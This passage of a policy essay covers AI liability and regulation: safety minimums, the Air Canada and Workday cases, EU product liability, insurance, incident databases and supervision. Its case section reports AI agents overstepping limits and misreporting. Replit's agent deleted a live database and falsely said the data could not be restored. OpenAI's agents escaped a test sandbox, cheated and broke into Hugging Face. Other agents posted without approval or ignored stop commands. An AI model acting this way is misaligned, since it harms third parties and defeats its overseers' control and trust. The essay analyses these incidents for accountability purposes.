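Laufer and colleagues also tested what happens if the two companies renegotiate the split once they know about the rule. With a minimum of 0.49, the split that maximises their combined gain gives the developer almost 88% of the revenue. The developer then does half of the work instead of none, but the final level is still 0.49. The deal is also a strange one for the application company, which gains nothing. In 49,686 simulated games, backfiring appeared under all three bargaining methods they tried.

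In the fuller version of the model, companies can spend money on performance, which makes the product more useful, as well as on safety. A weak rule on the product can still reduce safety whenever the companies would have invested in both without it, even if the two goals compete for money to some extent. But if the companies would have spent everything on performance, safety starts at zero and no rule can lower it.

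That exception matters for frontier safety because a hospital may pay more for a tool that misses fewer allergies, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. The free-riding result therefore applies mainly to everyday reliability, which customers want and can sometimes measure. For catastrophic risks, the better argument for putting duties on developers is the older one that nobody else in the chain can do the work.

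### What the model leaves out

Treating safety as one number means assuming that the application company can always replace the developer's effort with its own. That is fairly realistic for missing allergies, which a second check can catch, but not for hidden knowledge of weapons, which the application company can't find or remove. A rule requiring the application company to deal with that knowledge would be useless rather than counterproductive.

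The model also assumes that every company obeys. An application company left with 0.0049 would be strongly tempted to cheat, especially if the regulator had few inspectors. The model further assumes that the application company can only add to safety, but fine-tuning sometimes weakens an AI model's refusals, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge.

Competition could weaken this result considerably. If a developer stopped working on long documents, a rival could offer a better model, and the application company might switch. A developer that serves hospitals, game studios and law firms can't easily cut back for the regulated customers alone, because all its customers use the same model. Laufer and colleagues mostly analyse one developer with one customer, and leave competition among developers and among customers for later research.

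They present theorems and simulations, not data on how any developer has responded to a law. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model does not measure any existing law. Colorado's act, for instance, mostly requires notices, explanations and human review, none of which is a minimum level of safety. The EU AI Act puts duties on both developers and the makers of high-risk systems, which is closer to the last row of the table. Until the end of 2027, though, only the developers' duties apply, which is the opposite of the arrangement that backfires.

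The practical warning is still useful, because regulators can easily set a weak minimum by accident. They often base a standard on what careful companies already do, since nobody can then call it impossible. In the worked example, a regulator that measured the market at 0.5 and chose a cautious minimum of 0.45 would bring the product down to 0.45. Before setting a standard for application companies, a regulator should at least ask which of the developer's efforts those companies rely on, and whether anything would keep those efforts going.

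### Paying after the harm

Liability makes a company pay for harm it has caused, so it can influence every company in the chain without anyone setting a minimum level of safety. Laufer and colleagues don't model liability, but their formulas can be adapted to include it. Suppose each unit of safety also saved each company 0.5 in expected damages. Each company would then contribute 0.5, and safety would reach 1. If all the damages fell on the application company instead, it would contribute 0.75 and the developer would still contribute 0.25. Safety would again be 1, but the total cost would be 0.625 instead of 0.5, because the application company would be doing some work that the developer could do more cheaply.

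This never backfires, because a company never reaches a legal minimum at which its partner can stop worrying. But the calculation assumes that victims always sue, courts always identify the right company, and the company can always pay. These assumptions do not always hold in real cases.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024, concerned a deployer. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website said the reduction was not available after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

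Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, as if it were a separate legal person. The tribunal rejected this, finding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

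The result seems right, because only the airline knew its fare policy, and it could most easily have corrected the chatbot. Whoever built the underlying software was not a party to the case, so the ruling put no direct pressure on them. The case also shows why liability works poorly for small losses. Most people would not go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, so a company may save more by leaving a chatbot unchecked than it pays in damages.

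### The vendor in the middle

In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, a job applicant sued the company that supplied the recruitment software rather than the employers that used it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 in the morning.

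Workday replied that a software vendor is not an employer. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could still be liable as the employers' agent if they had given it a task they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, even if software did the rejecting.

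Lin tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know the tool does this, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the law also exempted the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, and the company that could most easily prevent the harm would have no reason to.

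According to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, Lin dismissed the claims that Workday discriminated on purpose but kept the claims that its tools put some groups at a disadvantage. In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law go ahead. One reason, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, was that Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California. If that reasoning survives, the law of California, where many AI companies are based, could affect hiring in other states.

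The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. They asked for this in September 2026. Hoff (2026) reports in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* that they argued separate lawsuits would be too expensive and complex. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* describes their main evidence. Their experts found gaps in rejections of more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women. The applicants also point to rejections sent at night and at weekends, often soon after the application.

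The number of standard deviations in those figures measures how hard a gap is to explain by chance, and in a very large group even a small gap is hard to explain that way. With a million applicants in each of two groups and about 90% of them rejected, a difference of less than one percentage point would be enough to reach 18 standard deviations. The evidence could therefore show convincingly that a gap exists without showing that it is large or that Workday's tools caused it.

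Workday replied on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's argument that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says that recruiters make the decisions. According to its filing, applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and almost 500 that did not. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing anyway.

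More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age, and Workday has asked Lin to break that group up too. To belong to it, a person must show that the features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. Workday may be right, but rejected applicants usually have no way of finding out whether this happened to them. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report, says experts think such lawsuits are rare partly because many applicants don't know that employers use AI.

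Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the tools discriminate. If applicants can sue as a group, Workday will face a financial threat large enough to affect how it designs its products. If they can't, each would have to sue separately over one or a few jobs, and hardly anyone would do that.

Lawsuits also reveal less than one might hope. In May 2026 another judge in the case refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that the judge found the data protected by attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers had curated it. This protection may make companies more willing to test, since they need not fear creating evidence against themselves. But it also encourages them to run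 the tests through their lawyers, so the employers and applicants who need the results may never see them.

The reasoning in *Mobley* would be hard to apply to the developer of a general-purpose model. Workday's potential liability depends on employers having handed it part of the hiring process. A developer that sells text generation to thousands of businesses is much less involved in any hiring decision. An applicant suing the developer would probably have to argue that the model was a defective component, and American courts have little experience with that argument in AI cases.

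### Europe's new product liability rules

EU law will soon make that argument easier for some victims. The new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

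Suppose the notes tool omits a penicillin allergy and a patient is seriously injured. The patient can claim against the application company as the product's manufacturer. If the fault lies in the model, the patient can probably also claim against the developer as the maker of a defective component. Each liable company has to pay the full compensation if necessary, and the companies can then argue about how to split it. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the product around its model, for example because the software cut long notes short.

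This is roughly what a victim needs when the cause of the harm is somewhere in a chain of companies. The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose relevant documents, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If the case is too technically complex for the victim to prove, it can be enough for them to show that a defect was likely. A manufacturer can also be liable for faults that arise after the sale, as long as it still controls the product, for instance through updates.

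Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so neither Mobley nor Moffatt could have used it. The company whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into could not have used it either, because it protects individuals. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over carelessness with AI. As a result, many of these claims depend on each country's ordinary law.

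The chain of liability also has gaps. Someone who shares software for free outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a product is not, so an application company that builds on such a model could have to pay for the developer's mistake. If the hospital only uses the tool, it is not a manufacturer, and the patient would have to claim against it under medical negligence law. A copy of the tool sold before 9 December normally stays under the old rules, even if it injures someone years later, unless a later update changes it substantially.

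Under the directive, a court also presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems could count as such requirements once they apply. Until then, an injured patient has one fewer way to prove a defect.

### Who pays under the contract

Under the directive, companies can't use a contract to escape their duty to victims. But they can mostly decide between themselves who bears the cost, which affects how much care each takes.

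Suppose the application company pays the developer €300,000 a year for access to the model. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to about one year's fees. If the application company has to pay an injured patient €5 million in court-awarded damages, it could recover at most €300,000, or 6%, from the developer under such a limit. That customer's contract would then give the developer little financial reason to fix the model, even if a court had found that the fault lay in the model. A large hospital chain might negotiate a higher limit, but a start-up normally accepts the standard terms.

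Contracts can also move a risk to the company best placed to control it. Since 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over their models' output. This makes sense because the developer chose the training data and the customer can't inspect it. The promise also made cautious customers more willing to buy. Developers generally haven't offered the same protection for wrong answers, which are far more common and depend more on how the customer uses the model.

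Some laws, including Colorado's, limit these arrangements. In *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*, Smith, Gambrell & Russell expects the *Mobley* case to increase the risk of disputes over indemnification (a promise to cover someone else's losses). An employer and its vendor may each have assumed that the other would pay.

The best contract for the notes tool would make whichever party caused a harm pay for it. The developer would pay if it had known about a fault and not warned its customers, the application company if it had ignored a warning or never tested the product, and the hospital if it had used the tool in a way the instructions forbade. Each party would then have a financial reason to do the part that the others can't do.

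### What insurers will cover

Insurance can turn the risk of a future lawsuit into a yearly premium. An insurer that charged less for a tool with a tested allergy check would give the application company a reason to add one before anyone was hurt. Similarly, fire insurers have long charged less for buildings with sprinklers.

Many insurers would rather avoid the risk. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that insurers can add to general business liability policies to exclude claims arising from generative AI. Because the clauses are optional, two businesses with the same tool may have very different cover. The garden centre in Denver should check its policy for such an exclusion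 before it lets software score applicants.

Insurers are nervous because a fault in one AI model could lead to claims from many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 300 hospitals, each with a 1% chance a year of a serious claim over an AI summary. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about three a year and set its prices accordingly. But if all 300 hospitals use the same model, a faulty update could injure patients at every one of them in the same week. One such disaster a century would produce the same average of three claims a year, yet the insurer would need enough money to pay 300 at once.

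Since 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London have sold policies through a start-up, Armilla, that cover losses caused by AI tools that perform badly. To price such a policy, an insurer needs test results for the actual product, so it may be able to demand information that a small customer could not. This could put useful pressure on suppliers, although insurers have few past claims to learn from and the models keep changing.

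### Whether liability could replace separate rules

Perault and others who want to rely on existing law can fairly say that liability avoids many of the problems with regulation. Liability needs no compute threshold, it applies to harms that no legislator foresaw, and a careful company pays little. The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that liability works best when companies know more about a risk than regulators do, and works badly when victims are unlikely to sue or the damage is more than the company can pay.

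Lawyers and economists often say that the law should put the cost of a harm on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. For the notes tool, it is hard to tell who that is from a single case. Suppose an application company could add an allergy check for €50,000, while the developer would have to spend €5 million to correct the model. In a lawsuit over one tool, the application company could have prevented the harm more cheaply. But if 500 products have the same fault, 500 separate checks would cost €25 million, five times as much as the developer's repair. A court that hears only one patient's case may never learn about the other 499 products.

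A rule could deal with this better, for instance by requiring developers to tell customers about serious known faults. The application company would then have a fair chance to prevent the harm, and a court would have a record of the disclosure if the company failed to do so. The rule would not have to settle who should pay for every repair.

Liability gives a frontier developer too little reason to prevent damage larger than it can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, so society would gain from a safeguard that removed the risk for $500 million a year. But the developer can't lose more than $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. An owner who thought only about money would refuse to buy the safeguard, even if every court worked perfectly.

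American law requires the operators of nuclear reactors to buy insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but it limits what the industry as a whole has to pay. The fund gives victims more money than one operator could. The limit leaves some of the risk with the public, and operators must also be licensed and inspected. Requiring AI developers to buy insurance would help only up to the amount that insurers were willing to cover, and insurers are currently trying to cover less.

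The law professor Gabriel Weil's more ambitious proposal is for courts to add punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been catastrophic. The developer would then pay for the largest risks in advance, since an actual catastrophe could bankrupt it or leave no courts to hear the case. The 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents might qualify. The company they broke into may have lost relatively little, but the incident was evidence about what similar agents could do elsewhere.

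The idea deserves more attention than it has had, because it would reward developers for reducing risks that no regulator had thought of. Its main difficulty is that a judge or jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. A less serious accident also has to happen first and harm someone who is willing to sue, because otherwise the developer would not have paid for the risk before the catastrophe.

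## Which harms have occurred and who could have prevented them

Insurers, judges and legislators have to learn from past accidents, and three public projects try to track those involving AI. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that records harms and near misses from AI in use. Its case numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to find cases in the news, and listed about 19,565 in early December. Researchers at MIT use language models to sort the AI Incident Database's cases by cause, severity and stage.

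The OECD total is more than ten times as large partly because it includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD's entries for the first two days of December include a breach of Canadian government networks that affected 4,600 people and organisations. They also include a warning from Elon Musk that AI could wipe out humanity.

### Mostly fraud and fakes

About half of the cases in MIT's analysis were intentional. The largest group involved malicious actors, mostly committing fraud, and the most common use of AI was to make fake videos. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorted the 148 cases added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026. Scams and impersonation accounted for 27, political influence for 25, and errors in court filings and other formal documents for 19. Only 11 concerned agents and cybersecurity, and 5 jobs, prices and profiling.

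Much of this harm comes from people outside the chain of developer, application company and deployer. A hospital can't stop a fraudster from cloning a patient's voice, however well it manages its own AI. The company that offers the voice tool can make the fraud harder, and the police can pursue the fraudster. These cases give some support to Perault's view that governments should spend more on enforcing existing law.

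The collections are less useful for deciding which company could have prevented a harm. The AI Incident Database lists the alleged developer and deployer of each system, who are sometimes the same. For example, its *Large language model developers* page has a heading for cases in which the developers also deployed the system, and a complaint about ChatGPT appears there. But a company that built or ran a system is not necessarily at fault. MIT separates human causes from AI causes but does not distinguish developers from deployers.

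MIT also finds that the share of cases involving intentional harm grew each year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. Models became more reliable over those years, but a large increase in fake videos would also lower the share of these failures, even if the number of failures kept rising.

### What the collections miss

All three collections depend heavily on what journalists publish. A newspaper may report a fake video of a politician, but not an allergy missing from a patient's notes if a nurse noticed the omission in time. The collections also don't count the times people used AI without trouble, so they can't show how often AI use causes harm.

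The editors' choices affect the totals too. After reading about fake election videos in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press for older cases and found a cluster of them. Atherton warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm happens. Cases can also be added years late. In mid-2026 the database gained a wrongful arrest from 2021 and a 2023 case in which an AI navigation system allegedly contributed to a stroke during sinus surgery.

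Recorded new cases rose by 37%, from the 108 that Atherton counted between November 2025 and January 2026 to 148 between May and July. The rise could equally reflect more harm or more searching. The same doubt applies to the 50% annual rise in reported incidents from 2022 to 2024 that Booth (2026) describes in TIME.

The cases are also difficult to classify. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts separately rated the same ten cases. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Four of the eight language models in the study did worse than chance at assigning the EU AI Act's risk levels until the researchers rewrote the instructions. MIT's estimate that 26% of cases involve high-risk systems is therefore very rough.

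Only 2% of the cases happened before deployment, but outsiders rarely see what happens inside a developer's laboratory, so this figure doesn't show that testing is safe. A list of past events also gives little warning of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, and near misses are more informative. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents.

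### Five cases

Individual cases are better evidence about prevention than the totals. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed a tool that scored job applicants. The AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* page says Amazon reportedly trained it on ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and press reports said it learned to favour men. Amazon built the tool for its own use, so no other company could have found the fault.

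Most employers buy their hiring tools, so they share responsibility with the vendors. Plaintiffs in a January 2026 case allege that Eightfold AI's software secretly scored applicants for employers. If that is true, either Eightfold or the employers could have told the applicants, and Colorado's act would require the employers to do so.

In 2024 police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon, reportedly after a face recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. A more accurate system would have made the mistake less likely, but the police could have avoided the arrest by looking for other evidence first.

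The clearest example of an agent damaging a company's own data is from July 2025, when a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was using the agent to build an application and had told it to change nothing. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive said the deletion should never have been possible, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones.

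gentic.news reports that a Meta employee asked an internal agent to analyse a question on a forum, and the agent posted advice there without approval. This led to a security incident that gave unauthorised employees access to sensitive data for nearly two hours.

In the fifth case, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

| What happened | Immediate cause | What the developer could have done | What the application company could have done | What the deployer could have done | Rule that fits |
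| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's recruitment tool favoured men | Training data mostly from men | Compare scores for men and women | Same company | Same company | Use-based rule on hiring; discrimination law |
| Florida police arrested the wrong man | Police relied on a false match | Measure and publish error rates | Present a match as a lead, not an identification | Find other evidence before the arrest | Use-based rule on policing |
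| Replit's agent deleted a live database | The agent ignored an instruction and had access to live data | Train the model to respect such instructions | Keep test and live data apart | Keep a separate backup | Contract and ordinary liability |
| Meta's agent exposed internal data | The agent posted advice without approval | Train the model to ask first | Make the software block unapproved posts | Check the advice before acting on it | Privacy and data security law |
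| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Agents with reduced safeguards looked for test answers outside the test | Monitor the test and isolate it better | Not involved | Not involved; the victim could only defend itself | Frontier rule that covers internal testing |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well the company's models could hack. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents worked on isolated virtual computers without internet access, but could download software through an internal service. They exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Some then looked for the answers to the tasks, inferred that Hugging Face might have them, and broke in.

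About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to a METR investigation described in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The harm to customers seems to have been small. In a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face said it found that the agents reached no customer content except five datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests.

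The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most already had the right answers through cheating. Some had read online that the test also checked how agents found their answers, but OpenAI's version did not.

Agents also influenced one another, much as they did in Vaid's experiments. One agent reasoned that it should not harm a real company without authorisation, and paused. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. Other agents refused to take part.

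OpenAI had several chances to stop this. The agents' first message to each other dates from 12 May, and a team at the company noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the download service. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and the tests resumed after staff rebuilt the service. OpenAI already had monitors that checked models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

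In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that it left some safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability, which is impossible if a safeguard blocks the attempt. But monitoring can run during a test without making the model less capable. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools.

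Hugging Face had not deployed these agents, so it could not change their settings or enforce a contract. Better defences might still have limited the damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company has closed the flaws the agents first used and improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had also found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. Even so, the main responsibility surely lies with the company running the test.

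Hugging Face then tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack it had suffered, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers instead. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards, and OpenAI has since given it access to a programme for trusted security users.

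Schneier on Security asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under American computer-misuse law, and compares the break-in with the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the internet in 1988. A jury convicted the worm's author, Robert Morris, even though he had not meant to cause damage. But Morris deliberately released a program that entered other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside the test, so a prosecutor would probably struggle to prove intent. A frontier AI rule fits better if it covers unreleased models and incidents that hurt nobody, as the FRONTIER Act would.

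Companies other than developers run such tests too. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their models during testing, but a case at the research organisation Epoch AI involved a separate safety-testing firm, Trajectory Labs. In late October 2026, Trajectory Labs' agents tried to exploit flaws in Epoch AI's website and impersonated Epoch AI's staff. The firm said the agents ran on publicly available frontier models. A law covering only developers' own tests would therefore not have applied to this one.

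### When the government switched off a model

Frontier policy can also harm deployers by cutting off their access to a model. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

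Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need to check their users' nationality, which few software companies do. LBC reports that Anthropic also asked Amazon's cloud service to cut off "all users in all regions".

The government was worried about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. According to an Associated Press story in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), its concern began with a report from security researchers at Amazon. Anthropic thought there had been a misunderstanding, and said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers.

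The models were only days old, so few hospitals or shops can have come to depend on them. Security teams suffered the clearest losses. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, and that many companies were using it to look for flaws that attackers might exploit. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. They wrote that no real risk justified it, but they wanted the models back and may not have seen the government's evidence.

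A small group of American security firms regained Mythos 5 in late June, and the government lifted the order on 30 June, according to Euronews (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic then restored Fable 5 worldwide. Most users had gone without it for about 19 days. Mythos 5 returned only to American organisations that the government had approved.

If the hospital's notes tool had run on Fable 5, the ward would have lost its summaries on a Friday evening, even though nobody had found a fault in them. Anthropic's other models still worked, so the application company could have switched to one, but would have had to test the tool again first. The hospital could not have prevented the order, but it could have kept its staff ready to work from the full notes.

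A government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model quickly. When the danger allows, a few days' notice would let deployers arrange a replacement, though it would also give attackers more time with the model.

### One company or two

In most of these cases, one company or public body could have prevented the harm on its own. The police could have checked the match, and Air Canada could have corrected its chatbot. Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, where a research study reportedly used patient data in AI tools without authorisation, could have enforced its own privacy rules without a developer's help. OpenAI could have monitored its own tests. Replit could have kept the live database out of its agent's reach, whichever model the agent used.

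When one company has the information needed to prevent a harm and another has the control, both have to act. An employer may not know how a recruitment tool scores people, and the supplier may not know how much weight the employer gives to the scores. This is part of the dispute over Workday, and the allergies missing from the notes tool are another example of the same problem.

Agents are probably making this group larger. A deployer often controls an agent through instructions, which work only if the model follows them and the software passes them on. In two cases, people gave sensible instructions but could not make the agent follow them. Lemkin told Replit's agent to change nothing, and in February 2026 an agent reportedly kept trying to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite her commands to stop.

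Limiting an agent's permissions is more dependable than instructing it, as it was for the notes tool. Harms that depend on two companies will therefore increase fastest where deployers give agents broad access and rely on instructions to restrain them. The evidence is still a handful of cases, mostly from press reports, and the 11 agent and cybersecurity cases in Atherton's summer count can't establish a trend.

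Agents can also harm organisations that have no connection with the system. Hugging Face and Epoch AI had not chosen the models or set the agents' permissions. Their safety depended partly on their own defences and partly on how careful the organisation running the agents was. That organisation could as easily be a bank or a hospital as a developer.

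## One supervisor or several

Suppose a British bank's AI agents broke into another company's systems. The financial regulator would know the bank well but might have nobody who could work out why the agents did it. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, has people who could, but it has no power over banks.

The number of supervisors needn't match the number of laws. Dozens of authorities enforce the EU AI Act, while Britain's Information Commissioner enforces two laws, on data protection and freedom of information.

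### What a single body makes easier

Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and AI companies pay them far more than governments do. If twenty regulators competed for them, each might hire one or two. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper by the Tony Blair Institute and people from industry, universities and campaign groups, reported that Britain had allocated £400 million to its testing institute until the end of the decade and £10 million to improve existing regulators' abilities. Ten regulators sharing the £10 million equally would have had £1 million each.

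Secrecy is another reason to give the work on models to a single supervisor. Developers are reluctant to show unreleased models to outsiders, and every extra body with access is another target for thieves. Secrecy matters much less for a hospital's notes tool, which anyone can buy.

The main argument for several supervisors is that they know their sectors. An expert on language models can measure how often a summary omits an allergy, but a medicines regulator has a better idea of how many such errors a ward can tolerate and which checks doctors will skip on a busy night. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a British minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that sector regulators are best placed to know the risks and how to reduce them. Relying on sector regulators only works where a sector has one, and the Tony Blair Institute points out that educational technology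 does not.

Supporters of a single AI regulator say it would end duplicate work and give people one place to report problems. It would be easier to find, but it wouldn't replace the medicines regulator or the data protection regulator. Hospitals must obey medical and privacy law whether or not they use AI, so a single AI regulator could add to the number of regulators they deal with.

Either arrangement can suffer from capture, where a regulator starts to serve the industry it regulates. A single supervisor that deals with five developers, and depends on their cooperation to get information, has a strong reason to stay friendly with them. The industry would find it harder to win over ten regulators, though each could grow too close to its own sector.

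### The EU's AI Office and national authorities

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only supervisor of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. National authorities supervise most AI systems. But the Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, makes the AI Office the only supervisor of AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, and of systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the same group.

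The rule for developers' own systems has exceptions. National authorities still supervise regulated products such as medical devices, as well as AI for critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems provided by police, border agencies and financial institutions.

Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks emergency patients. If an application company built the software on somebody else's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the product. If the model's developer also built the product, the AI Office supervises both, unless the product is a medical device, in which case a national authority supervises the product. The hospital always answers to a national authority, because the AI Office supervises a deployer only if it is also the maker or belongs to the maker's group.

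This helps when one company makes both the model and the product, because one investigator can trace a fault through both. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the AI Office's new powers, which include inspecting premises, accepting binding commitments and imposing fines. A small country's authority might struggle to use such powers against Google. But which supervisor is responsible depends on who owns the model and the product. If a developer bought the application company, the ranking software could move to a different supervisor even if its code stayed the same.

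A maker's report of a serious incident can also bypass the authority in the country where the harm occurred. The maker of a high-risk system under the AI Office's supervision reports to the AI Office, which must promptly tell the authority in the country where the maker or its legal representative is based. For many American AI companies, that country is Ireland. If one of these companies' systems harmed a patient in Lisbon, the AI Office would have to tell the Irish authority, and the Portuguese authority would have to rely on the hospital's own report.

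A national authority that suspects such a maker of breaking the law can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. In that time, a hospital with 200 emergency patients a day would rank about 24,000 patients. The national authority could still take action against the hospital, but not against the software's maker.

Putting two laws in one institution doesn't guarantee that its staff can share what they know, either. The Commission also enforces the EU's law on large online platforms. According to the Omnibus's recitals, officials may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

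The Omnibus promises the AI Office adequate resources, including permanent technical experts, but gives no figure. The AI Office can also charge companies the full cost of investigating their violations. That helps, but the office needs investigators in place before it can find violations and recover those costs.

### Britain's tester without legal powers

Britain has no general AI law. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* describes how the AI Security Institute tests frontier models under voluntary agreements, while existing regulators supervise use. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office covers personal data, Ofcom covers online safety, and the finance and medicines regulators cover their own fields.

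The institute dates from 2023 and is much better funded than its American counterpart. The Greek news site Reporter.gr puts its yearly budget at about £66 million. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The institute's funding did not guarantee it access to models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the institute test it first. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had access. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.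 ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which came out on 22 September. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change. Asked whether it would last, he said that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

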